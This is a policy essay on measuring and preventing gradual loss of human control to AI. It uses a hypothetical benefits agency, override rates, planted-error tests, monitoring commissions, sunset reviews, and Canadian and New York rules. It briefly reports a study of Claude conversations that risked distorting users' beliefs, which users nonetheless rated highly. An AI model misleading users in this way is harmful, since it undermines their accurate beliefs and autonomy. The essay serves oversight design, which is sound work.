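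The benefits agency is a harder case for the model. A person formally makes or approves every decision until year 9, so anyone counting coalitions from the rulebook would find full human control in year 7. Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. A caseworker had a little over three hours per claim in year 1 and less than seven minutes in year 7. Recording these times each year and comparing them with a fixed baseline would have revealed the change while the rulebook still indicated full human control.

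Moon and Boudreaux want evaluators to test how AI affects human decision-making, alongside the usual tests of what a model can do. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as critical infrastructure. RAND is developing "agency audits" that governments and companies could run on each new model. Each audit would have to specify how an organisation plans to use the model, because one office could use it to draft letters and another to decide claims.

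### Heavy use of AI

Usage is much easier to count than influence. Metaculus reports that 15 per cent of American workers were using AI daily in May 2026, though its forecasters think some workers may not realise how many of their tools contain it. Metaculus also takes a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI from Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on conversations with Claude. Such measures describe what people currently use AI for and usually aren't meant as predictions. For instance, teachers have high exposure ratings, but Metaculus' forecasters expect the number of teachers to fall only slightly because parents and schools will want people in classrooms.

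Heavy use may also give people more influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, points out that people who have AI write all their code haven't necessarily lost anything important. Boudreaux himself says his agency has grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make. But he writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, since he worries that he will accept whatever it offers. A usage count would be the same whether or not he took this precaution.

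The forum post suggests asking whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more control than one who prompts a model and picks from the results. Power without understanding isn't worth much, and the post gives the example of a remote control with unlabelled buttons that controls the universe. It also recommends interviewing people who use AI, which would be slow and expensive but could distinguish cases that look identical in usage data.

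The largest direct study so far, *Who's in Charge?*, looks at individuals. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude using a tool designed to protect users' privacy. They define people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because a conversation usually doesn't show what the user did next, the researchers mainly measured its potential to cause such disempowerment.

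Even the most common kind of severe potential, that of seriously distorting someone's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as raising the risk. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. Some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages, with advice on timing, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. A few later regretted what they had sent, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

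The researchers also studied conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users voluntarily gave feedback. Those with moderate or severe potential appeared to become more common, particularly after May 2025. The timing matched the release of new Claude models, but the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed, and the researchers do not claim to know the cause. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A watchdog that relied on satisfaction surveys might therefore conclude that things were going well in the conversations most likely to mislead people.

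This evidence about individuals is only indirectly relevant to gradual disempowerment. The study's definition also excludes most loss of skill. Somebody who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS does not count as disempowered, because the lost skill was not essential to seeing the world accurately or acting on their values. That seems sensible for one traveller, but a body monitoring a whole country would also have to ask whether anybody could still navigate if GPS failed.

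### What a low override rate means

At the benefits agency, an override rate of 2 per cent could hide very different situations. If officers never reject a sound recommendation, the override rate equals the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the officers catch. The agency could reach 2 per cent in either of these ways:

| | Good AI, alert officers | Poor AI, passive officers |
|---|---|---|
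| AI error rate | 2.5% | 10% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 20% |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors in 300,000 claims | 7,500 | 30,000 |
| Errors that reach claimants | 1,500 | 24,000 |

Planted errors can help distinguish alert officers from passive ones. An agency could mix, say, 100 deliberately faulty recommendations into its officers' queue and withdraw any they approve before a claimant is affected. Alert officers might catch about 80 of them, and passive officers about 20. The forum post on measuring disempowerment proposes this kind of test to find out whether overseers are "rubber-stamping" AI decisions, but reports no results from a real office.

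Auditors could also distinguish the two cases by deciding a random sample of claims again, since 0.5 per cent of finished decisions would be wrong in one case and 8 per cent in the other. But auditors learn less about the officers as the AI gets better. If the AI makes one error in every thousand claims, a sample of a thousand will contain about one error, too few to show whether officers would notice a mistake. Planted errors are most useful then, because the AI's record gives people the least reason to keep checking.

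Tests that use planted errors also have limits. A commenter on the forum post notes that they will concentrate on the kinds of failure that testers expect and can easily create. They also miss institutional problems. An officer may see a mistake but approve the decision anyway for fear of being blamed for a delay, or may report the mistake to managers who take months to respond. And an officer who can spot a planted error in an AI's reasoning may still be unable to decide a claim alone, starting from a blank form.

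### Measures that become targets

People can manipulate any of these measures once money or reputations depend on it. Suppose a minister, worried about passive officers, requires an override rate of at least 5 per cent. Raising the rate from 2 to 5 per cent takes 9,000 more overrides a year. Hurried officers could meet the target by rejecting recommendations at random. If the AI was good, nearly all of those recommendations would have been right, so thousands of claimants would get the wrong decision while human control appeared to be getting stronger.

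A requirement for a minimum number of people in every decisive coalition would be easy to meet by appointing people who always follow the AI's advice. A rule that AI must present at least five options could produce one serious proposal and four that nobody would choose. A government could even keep labour's share of income high by paying people for work nobody needs, and the figure would then no longer show that the state or employers depended on workers.

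Using several measures together makes this harder. Officers who reject claims at random would raise the override rate but would do no better on planted errors, provided nobody told them which cases were planted. An outside team could also decide a small sample of claims each year without seeing the AI's recommendation. By year 9 the agency would have to borrow this team from elsewhere. Comparing the team's decisions with the agency's would test both the AI and the officers, and the time and help the team needed would give some idea of *Q*.

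## Standing monitoring commissions

That outside team needs an employer every year, including years when nobody is worried, and the employer should not be the agency whose decisions the team checks. One candidate is a standing monitoring commission, which would measure the same things on a fixed timetable and publish the results. Parliament would create the commission by law, and it would not answer to the organisations it measures.

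Other bodies do parts of this job. Australia's royal commission on Robodebt could summon witnesses, but it began after the harm and closed once it had reported. A regulator can last for decades, but it mostly applies rules to particular firms or offices and has little reason to visit those that comply. A safety team at an AI company studies that company's own models, and its managers can reassign it. Scientific panels summarise studies that others chose to do, so they cannot report how many caseworkers can still decide a claim unaided if nobody has counted them.

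### Choices in designing a commission

A commission will mostly find what its mandate tells it to look for, and one told to record harms would miss much of a slow loss of control. The law would have to specify what to count, such as the number of people who can decide a claim without AI, and require every report to compare those counts with a fixed baseline that the commission recorded at the start. If the commission compared them with the previous year's counts instead, it would miss the change for the same reason the agency's managers did.

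The commission also needs data that agencies may not want to share or may not have. Governments buy much of their software from private vendors. *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, a Georgetown University concept paper (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), points out that American freedom-of-information law lets vendors keep many features of these systems secret. Agencies can also struggle to learn how the systems they bought work. The commission therefore needs the power to demand documents from vendors as well as agencies.

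A commission's independence depends on who appoints its members, who can dismiss them and who sets its budget. Long fixed terms and multi-year budgets make it harder for a minister to retaliate against the commission.

Lastly, the law can require the government to respond to the commission's findings. *AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026) lists required responses among the things that can give an advisory body real influence without binding powers. A veto over new AI systems would be stronger, but a commission that had approved a system would later have to report on the results of its own decision, and agencies would have more reason to hide things from it.

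### The UK Climate Change Committee

Britain's Climate Change Committee is probably the closest working precedent for such a commission. Greenhouse gases, like handovers of control to AI, build up through many decisions that look reasonable at the time, and much of the damage comes after the ministers responsible have left office.

The committee works towards targets that Parliament has written into law. One is for 2050, and the others are "carbon budgets", which cap the country's emissions over five years and which the government sets about twelve years ahead. The percentage targets all use 1990 emissions as their baseline, so a minister cannot improve the results by choosing a different starting year. Under the *Climate Change Act 2008*, the committee must report to Parliament every year, normally by 30 June, on how much progress the country has made, how much more it needs, and whether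 it is likely to meet the targets. In the second year after each budget ends, the committee must also explain how the country met the budget or why it failed.

Ministers then have to respond to the committee's points by 15 October, though they can move this deadline by order (*Climate Change Act 2008 Explanatory Notes*). In practice, responses come after that date. The UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025) went to the printer on 29 October, and its response to the 2022 report came on 30 March 2023, nine months after the report was published.

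The four governments of the United Kingdom jointly appoint the Climate Change Committee's chair and five to eight other members, according to official notes on the *Climate Change Act 2008*. Members of Parliament cannot serve, the staff are not civil servants, and the National Audit Office checks the accounts. *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova, 2018) put the average budget at £3.7 million a year and warned that budget cuts and slow ministerial approval of new members could hinder the committee's work. The committee can work without a general power to compel evidence largely because Britain already publishes detailed emissions statistics. A commission on human influence could not rely on having comparable statistics.

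### What the committee has changed

The most direct test is whether ministers do what the committee recommends. Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, classified the government's written answers to 592 recommendations made between 2009 and 2020. Ministers accepted 23 per cent of them, or about 136, and only 2 per cent of those, about three, in full. CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the same research, gives figures for the committee's two areas of work:

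| Government response | Cutting emissions (484 recommendations) | Adapting to climate change (108 recommendations) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, at least in part | 22% | 27% |
| Rejected | 47% | 49% |
| No clear commitment | 31% | 24% |

Written acceptance is an imperfect measure because ministers can give it easily, and the researchers did not check whether departments kept their promises. A rejection isn't always final either. The government was nearly five times as likely to accept a repeated adaptation recommendation as a new one. Unlike a royal commission that has closed, a permanent body can keep repeating its recommendations.

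Ministers were less receptive to recommendations with numerical targets. This is a difficulty for anyone designing a commission on AI, because ministers can easily accept a vague recommendation, such as "keep enough experienced staff", but it is almost impossible to check later whether they followed it.

The committee has had a clearer effect on debate in Parliament. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examined how politicians used its work between 2008 and 2018. Most supported the committee and treated it as a trusted source, and many used its analysis to hold the government to account. The study found little evidence that ministers used the committee's work merely to justify decisions they had already made.

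That later changed. Averchenkova, Machani and Pabreja (2026), in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, studied debates from March 2023 to March 2025 and found that members on the government side mostly cited the committee to support investment in fossil fuels and to justify policy reversals, while opposition members cited it to demand more ambition. Most participants still treated its analysis as authoritative, but nothing stopped them from quoting it selectively. A commission on AI should expect the same. If it reported that a benefits system made fewer errors but that fewer people could now check it, a minister who wanted to move quickly would quote only the first finding.

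The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) reports that Britain's emissions have fallen to half their 1990 level and that the country met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022. Almost half the reduction since 2008 came from electricity supply, where coal power has disappeared and renewable power has grown. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the committee, but its reports do reveal shortfalls early. In June 2026, it found credible plans for only 44 per cent of the cuts needed to reach the 2030 target, and no plans for 17 per cent.

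Governments seem to find it easier to accept the committee's advice about distant targets than about next year's policies. Beament's *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* reports that in June 2026 the government proposed cutting UK emissions by 87 per cent by 2040, in line with the committee's advice. The House of Commons approved the target by a comfortable majority, according to Holder's *'A decisive moment': MPs back new 2040 climate target*. Five months later, MPs on Parliament's Energy Security and Net Zero Committee criticised the government for failing to act on the advisory committee's recommendations.

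The committee's future now depends on elections. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the whole Act if they win the next election, a pledge that Ward (2025) disputes point by point in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Reform UK also wants to drop net zero policies. In September 2026 a Conservative MP was due to ask Parliament to abolish the Act and the committee, but the party dropped the plan the night before, according to *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* by Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP who fiercely opposes the idea. The committee published its 2026 report two days after Prime Minister Keir Starmer resigned, and its chair, Nigel Topping, used the launch to urge the next prime minister to "hold the course", as Gulf News reported in *UK must speed up switch to electric to hit climate goals*.

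### Fiscal councils

Fiscal councils provide better statistical evidence, because many countries have them and researchers can compare budget forecasts with outcomes. A fiscal council is an independent public body that assesses the government's budget plans. Some also write the official forecasts, as Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility does.

Governments that write their own forecasts tend to be optimistic. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), the economist Jeffrey Frankel studied 33 countries and found that official forecasts overstated the budget balance by an average of 0.2 per cent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 per cent two years ahead and 1.5 per cent three years ahead. The bias grew with the length of the forecast, which is a reason to be wary of any government's own account of where its use of AI will lead in ten years.

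Independent fiscal councils appear to help governments budget better. Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues found in *Independent fiscal councils* (2019) that EU countries with a council produced more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and complied better with their fiscal rules. Earlier work by Debrun and Tidiane Kinda at the International Monetary Fund suggested that simply having a council was not enough. It linked stronger budgets to particular features of councils, including political independence, a role in forecasting, a duty to monitor fiscal rules and a strong presence in public debate.

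These are correlations, and a government that already wants sound budgets is more likely to set up a council. Independent forecasters also make mistakes. The Office for Budget Responsibility overestimated British productivity growth for much of the 2010s. Still, the evidence on forecasts is encouraging, and a commission on AI could borrow the method. It could ask each department to forecast how many of its staff will be able to do a given job without AI in three years, publish the forecast, and compare it with the actual number then.

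### Existing and proposed bodies for AI

The *International AI Safety Report* is the most established effort to monitor AI's risks. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the roughly 100 experts who write it. The first full edition, in January 2025, discussed "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight because they trust AI systems too much or find them too complex. The 2026 edition has a section on risks to human autonomy. The experts review existing research but make no policy recommendations. They cannot demand data, and governments do not have to respond to the report.

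The United Nations General Assembly created a similar body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and produce an annual summary of evidence on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The mandate does not mention a slow loss of human influence, but "impacts" is broad enough for members to include it. Governments discuss the panel's work at a global meeting but have no duty to respond to particular findings.

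Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced it on 30 November 2026, his office described an international agreement that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact's central subject is human control, but Burnham warned of a fast danger, a tipping point at which AI begins to improve itself without human direction. Negotiators would have to settle whether the independent checks would also cover gradual handovers to AI in tax offices and hospitals.

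Cohen and colleagues propose two permanent bodies for the United States. An information commission, an idea they take from the legal scholar Margaret Kwoka, would collect and publish information about how the federal government works, so that citizens would not have to file a request for each piece of it. An Office of Government Integrity would inspect agencies' computer systems and could compel documents and testimony, examine networks directly and test them for weaknesses.

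The office would also have strict limits, because an inspector with access to every government system could do great damage. Cohen and colleagues would let it read systems but never change them, and bar it from seeing citizens' personal data directly. A legislative committee would receive regular reports from a tamper-proof log of everything the office did. The office could not block another agency's plans. Its main power would be to alert Congress and the public, and it would have to do so immediately in the most serious or irreversible cases.

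Neither body's remit mentions the slow loss of human influence. The office would look for systems that "concentrate undue power" in one part of the executive branch, which is mostly a concern about some officials gaining power over others. The paper also questions putting a person in charge of each decision, because reviewers may defer to the machine. It proposes that trained representatives guide claimants through the process and flag troubling cases, without authority to change the result. Experts would audit a share of decisions without seeing what the AI had recommended, and agencies would correct systematic errors for everyone affected. Claimants might well do better under this arrangement than with tired officers who have seven minutes per case, but an agency could follow all these proposals while employing very few people who can decide a claim.

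Astrachan and colleagues, a student team at Stanford Law School, started from the problem that police forces, prosecutors and courts buy AI tools they cannot evaluate. They compared four models for an oversight body on ease of launch, expertise, openness, stability, influence and speed of response. Advisory committees are quick to set up but often short-lived, like the US National Commission on Forensic Science. Agencies that serve Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office, have more expertise but are far from daily practice. Congressional committees can draw attention to a problem quickly, but their priorities shift with their leaders.

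Sentencing commissions came closest to a good balance. They write guidelines for judges, and have members from different parts of the justice system and a permanent research staff who study what courts actually do. They are harder to create than an advisory committee. The Stanford team worries about AI shifting power to vendors without anyone monitoring it, so its remit covers part of the problem of a slow loss of human control, but only in criminal justice and alongside more immediate concerns such as bias and unreliable results.

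### Influence without the power to give orders

A sceptic could object that a body which only reports changes nothing. The override rate at the benefits agency was visible, but nobody acted on it. British ministers rejected nearly half of the Climate Change Committee's recommendations and gave no clear commitment on many others. ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* cites research suggesting that Denmark's climate council had little influence because Danish parties make long-term climate policy through agreements with one another. So a design that works in one political system may fail in another.

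The precedents suggest that reporting has more effect when ministers have legal duties of their own. Averchenkova warned in 2018 that a government that neglected the committee's advice could face judicial review, a court case about whether it had acted lawfully. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's climate plans were unlawful because ministers had approved them without adequate information about whether they would meet the carbon budgets. Campaign groups brought both cases. The judges relied on ministers' duties under the Act because the committee's recommendations are not binding.

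Fiscal councils also give the public a more plausible forecast to compare with a finance minister's implausible one. Evidence from EU countries suggests that this improves ministers' forecasts even without legal action. But it only works if voters, journalists or lenders care about the difference. It is less clear who would punish a minister for letting caseworkers lose their skills while payments still arrived on time.

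A report needs readers with the power and the will to act on it. If gradual disempowerment goes far enough, legislators who mainly pass along what their AI advisers draft may not read a commission's findings closely either. This is a reason to start early, while Parliament still contains people who know how an office works without AI. It also suggests that a commission will be better at slowing the first few handovers than at reversing the last one.

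### A commission for the benefits agency

Suppose Parliament sets up a commission in year 1, when the agency's AI only drafts letters. The commission first records how the agency decides claims at that point. Every later report shows the current figures beside those from year 1.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who decide or approve claims | 600 | 600 | 20 | 0 |
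| Staff time available per claim | about 3 hours | about 3 hours | under 7 minutes | none |
| Override rate | no recommendations yet | 12% | 2% | no overseers left |

The commission could compel the agency to hand over these figures, its contracts, and the log of every recommendation that an officer changed. It could compel the vendor to disclose the dates of its model updates and the results of its own tests. Officials would have to give evidence if asked, and the agency would have to let the commission plant faulty recommendations in the officers' queue.

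The commission would also employ the outside team of experienced caseworkers and give it 100 finished claims a month, chosen at random, to decide again. At about three hours each, 1,200 claims a year would keep two or three people busy. If 8 per cent of the agency's decisions were wrong, a year's sample would usually give an estimate between 6.5 and 9.5 per cent. If only 0.5 per cent were wrong, the estimate would usually be below 1 per cent.

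The Georgetown ban on access to personal data would make this difficult, since caseworkers have to read about a claimant to decide a claim. To solve this, the caseworkers could work inside the agency's own systems, under its confidentiality rules, while the commission picks the cases and receives only the results.

Two further duties would matter most. The agency would have to give the commission six months' notice before the number of people deciding claims fell below 450, three-quarters of the baseline. The minister would have to answer each recommendation within four months, accepting or rejecting it with reasons. British ministers have often avoided a clear commitment on climate recommendations, so the law should not allow an answer that neither accepts nor rejects the recommendation.

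In year 7 the director wants to cut the number of caseworkers from 600 to 20. The commission publishes the plan and recommends keeping 150 people to decide some claims from start to finish. It cannot stop the cuts or make the agency rehire anyone, but the minister now has to defend to Parliament the whole change since year 1, which nobody had to do before. Going by the climate committee's record, the minister may well refuse the recommendation, perhaps by quoting the commission's own finding that the AI makes few mistakes. The commission can repeat the recommendation in year 8, when many of the 580 people who left could still do the job.

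## Periodic review of authority given to AI

A periodic review requires a named official or a legislature to decide, on a date fixed in advance, whether an AI system should keep the authority it holds. A commission's warning, for example that the benefits agency is about to lose its caseworkers, requires no such decision, and a minister can ignore it.

That power is the system's delegated authority, and it includes shaping decisions as well as making them. A review that covered only final decisions would have left out the agency's AI until year 9, because a person signed every decision before then.

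Most reviews of government software check whether it works, usually by looking at its errors, speed and fairness. A review of authority examines whether the agency should still leave the decision to a machine, and whether it could take the decision back. In year 7 the benefits agency would do well in a performance review, since auditors find fewer errors than in year 1, but it would do badly in a review of authority if it could no longer decide most claims without the AI. An agency that reviews only performance will not learn this, and people are less likely to check when the AI performs very well.

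### Reassessment, expiry and registers

The mildest form of review is scheduled reassessment, in which an agency examines a system on set dates. If the agency misses a date or writes a cursory report, the system normally stays in use. Under a sunset clause, by contrast, the system's authority ends on a set date unless someone renews it.

Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* describes two kinds of sunset clause. Under one, the law simply expires, which suits emergencies. Under the other, legislators can extend the law after an evaluation, so its drafters have to choose the length of the trial, the criteria for the evaluation, the majority needed to extend it, and whether a renewed law faces another review or becomes permanent. Permanence after one good review would be a poor choice for AI, because a system like the benefits agency's would have passed its first review easily.

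Frazier wants sunset clauses on laws that regulate AI, so that outdated rules don't slow progress. To guard against gradual disempowerment, sunset clauses should instead apply to permission to automate. If nobody renews an agency's permission to process claims with AI, the claims go back to human caseworkers, whereas letting a rule that requires caseworkers expire would leave the agency free to automate.

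Both kinds of review require knowing which powers an agency has delegated to AI. A public register would list each power, the official who approved its delegation and when, how people did the work at that time, and the date of the next review.

### Twenty reviews that all pass

Suppose a review passes if the share of cases that people actually decide has fallen by no more than 5 per cent of its level at the previous review. A share of 100 per cent could then fall to 95 per cent by the first review and 90.25 per cent by the second. If the share falls by the full 5 per cent before every review, 0.95ⁿ of the original share remains after *n* reviews.

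| Reviews passed | Fall since previous review | Original share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 5% | 77% |
| 6 | 5% | 74% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% |
| 14 | 5% | 49% |
| 20 | 5% | 36% |

All twenty reviews pass, but people have lost almost two-thirds of the decisions they started with. Comparing each review with a fixed baseline would reveal this loss much earlier. For example, if people had to keep at least three-quarters of their original share, the sixth review would fail.

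Reviewing more often makes the problem worse if reviewers accept the loss of another 5 per cent of the remaining share each time. Over twenty years, a review every two years would leave 60 per cent of the original share, an annual review 36 per cent, and a review every six months 13 per cent. A worried government that doubled the number of reviews could therefore speed up the loss while appearing more careful.

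People make this mistake even without a formal rule. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal, and so underestimated how far stocks had declined. An official who joins the benefits agency in year 7 would probably see a 2 per cent override rate as normal too.

A baseline can become outdated, since Parliament may abolish a benefit or merge two agencies, and a machine may be better at some of the work. Reviewers can still approve a large fall from the original baseline in the share of decisions people make if they think it was worthwhile, but they have to approve the whole fall. Measuring the share that people truly decide is a harder practical problem, because signatures would show 100 per cent until year 9. Planted errors would give a better estimate. The agency also has to take the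 first measurement before it automates anything.

### Texas agencies, American surveillance and nuclear plants

Texas has run a sunset process since 1977, under which a state agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. The Sunset Advisory Commission, with ten legislators and two members of the public, reviews about 130 agencies, usually once every twelve years. By the early 2020s the legislature had abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged or moved roughly 50 others. Four cycles of 130 agencies would come to about 500 reviews, so fewer than one in ten seems to have ended in outright abolition.

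The commission has had more effect on how agencies work. Since 2001 the legislature has adopted about four-fifths of its recommendations, far more than British ministers accept from their climate advisers. It presumably helps that legislators sit on the commission and that they must pass a bill anyway. About three dozen American states passed sunset laws after Colorado's in 1976, but a number later suspended or repealed them, partly because the reviews took so much of legislators' time.

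Legislators can also use a renewal deadline as leverage in an unrelated dispute. In 2017 Texas legislators ended their session without renewing the state medical board, which licenses doctors, or four other licensing boards. Nobody had concluded that Texas should stop licensing doctors, but a dispute over other bills had held up the renewal. The governor called a special session partly to renew the boards.

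Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a less encouraging case. It lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, which also captures messages from Americans who write to them. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In December 2023, shortly before it was due to expire, Congress put a four-month extension into the annual defence bill, which few members wanted to vote down. The 2024 renewal was for two years, to April 2026, while earlier ones were for five or six.

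The deadlines produced some restraint. The FBI's searches of this material for information about Americans fell from around 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 two years later, after the bureau tightened its rules as renewal approached. One large hacking investigation had inflated the first figure. But in 2024 a proposal to require warrants for such searches failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote, 212 to 212. Meanwhile the number of foreign targets more than tripled, from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 292,000 in 2024, although the growth usually looked modest compared with the year before.

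Expiry would not have stopped the collection at once, because a special court approves the programme for a year at a time and these approvals can outlast the law. Anyone writing a sunset clause for AI should check whether existing contracts or permissions could keep a system running after its authority expires.

Most countries with nuclear power, though not the United States, require a thorough safety review of each plant about every ten years. Reviewers compare the plant with current safety standards, which rise over time, so a plant that has stayed the same can fail. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency covers 14 subjects, including ageing equipment, staff and emergency planning. In 2021 France's regulator allowed the country's 32 oldest reactors to run past 40 years, on condition that their owner made upgrades to bring them closer to the newest design. But these are performance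 reviews, which assess whether a plant is safe enough to keep running and leave politicians to decide whether the country should rely on nuclear power.

American agencies' reviews of their own regulations have an uneven record. According to Frazier, nine federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very little. A 2014 study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90 per cent of the time, though this figure may overstate how much the reviews changed, since clarifying a sentence is a small change. Similar duties produced very different results under different administrations, which suggests that a duty to review guarantees little without people who want to act on the findings.

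### Canada's directive

Canada has one of the oldest review requirements specific to automated government decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019. Under it, a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system goes into use, then review and update it "on a scheduled basis" and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The directive also requires scheduled monitoring of outcomes and published information on how well the system meets its objectives.

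The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, whose guidance dates from May 2026, lets departments choose how often to review a system, but suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or have a high impact level. A department that scheduled a review every ten years would apparently comply.

The assessment asks 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. If a project earns at least 80 per cent of the points for precautions, its risk score drops by 15 per cent. The final score places the project in one of four levels. For example, a system with 98 risk points (58 per cent) is at Level III, but enough precautions lower its score to 83.3 (49 per cent) and move it to Level II. Under the 2023 text of the directive, a person must make the final decision at Level III, while the system may decide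 alone at Level II. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must pick the lowest-scoring option, so a system looks safer when they don't know about a risk.

The assessment includes a question about why a department wants to automate, which is part of a review of authority, but the department answers it when it has already designed a project and wants it approved. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, experts outside the project must also review systems at Level II and above. The department must publish that review before launch, but a scheduled reassessment does not by itself require a new one.

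Canada's directive has a better scope than a rule limited to final decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that rank applications using criteria the machine worked out, summarise a client's file, or recommend approval to an officer. The benefits agency's AI would probably come under the directive in year 3, when it produces rankings. But the directive excludes the Canada Revenue Agency and national security systems, and it exempts systems from before April 2020 unless a department significantly modifies them.

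There is little evidence of compliance. In April 2024 CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* found only 18 entries in the public register of assessments. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reported 22 by August. Researchers had meanwhile counted 303 uses of AI by government agencies in Canada, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. Many of those uses make no decisions about individuals and need no assessment, so an outsider could not tell how many broke the rules.

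The government has also relaxed the timetable for reviewing the directive itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) promised a review every six months. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extended the interval to two years in 2023. The original schedule would have produced eight reviews by then, but the government's later round of amendments followed only the fourth. Two years is probably more realistic. As part of that later round, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document every human override, which would help anyone who wants a baseline if the change survived from the draft.

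In November 2025 Canada added a broader register of AI systems, covering over 400 systems in 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use. The register describes what each system does, who built it and what data it uses, but leaves out most of the human judgement and training needed to run it. The paper concludes that the register offers "visibility without contestability". None of the fields the paper lists records how people did the work before or when anyone will next review the system. The "internal" label could mislead, since a tool that recommends decisions to caseworkers would presumably count as internal.

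These gaps would be fairly easy to fill. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, suggests linking each entry to its impact assessment where one exists. The government asked the public for suggested improvements between January and March 2026.

### New York's LOADinG Act

New York's governor signed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, in December 2024. The version the legislature passed required a state agency to assess an automated system before using it, before any material change, and at least every two years, an interval that Canada leaves open. If an assessment found biased or discriminatory results, the agency had to stop using the system. For public benefits and other decisions that materially affect people's rights or welfare, this version also required continuing "meaningful human review" by trained staff with the authority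 to change the outcome.

Lawmakers amended the act early in 2025, shifting much of its focus to a public inventory of automated tools and to protecting state employees from displacement. It is too new to have much of a record. The employee protection could matter more for human control than it seems, because an agency that cannot replace its caseworkers with AI still has people who can decide claims.

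At the benefits agency, an assessment every two years would have meant four assessments between year 1 and year 9. The AI was accurate, and if it was also unbiased, all four assessments could have been favourable.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

New York's requirement of meaningful review and Canada's requirement that a human make the final decision both assume that people can catch a system's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, thinks this assumption is false. Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world that make the same assumption and compared them with research on how people work with algorithms. Most of the research suggests that people can't catch mistakes reliably. They defer to automated advice without noticing, and when they do override it, they often make the result worse or more biased.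 Agency staff are also poorly suited to checking an algorithm's predictions, because agencies adopt algorithms to predict better than their staff can.

Green's second argument is that requiring a human overseer makes a doubtful system acceptable, so the agency no longer has to show that the system deserves to be used. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing provided that it did not determine the sentence. Green points out that the score is useless unless it changes some sentences, which is what the court was worried about. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. The requirement also lets managers and vendors blame the overseer who approved a decision if something goes wrong.

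The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, has since made a related criticism, warning about common but flawed assumptions behind human oversight (summarised in Simmons & Simmons, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

In place of these policies, Green proposes that an agency justify a high-stakes system before using it. The agency would have to show in writing that the system crosses no "red line", such as violating fundamental rights, that an algorithm suits this kind of decision, and that this particular algorithm is trustworthy. If the agency plans to rely on human overseers, it would need evidence that they improve the decisions. It would then publish this justification, and could not use the system until a public review had approved it.

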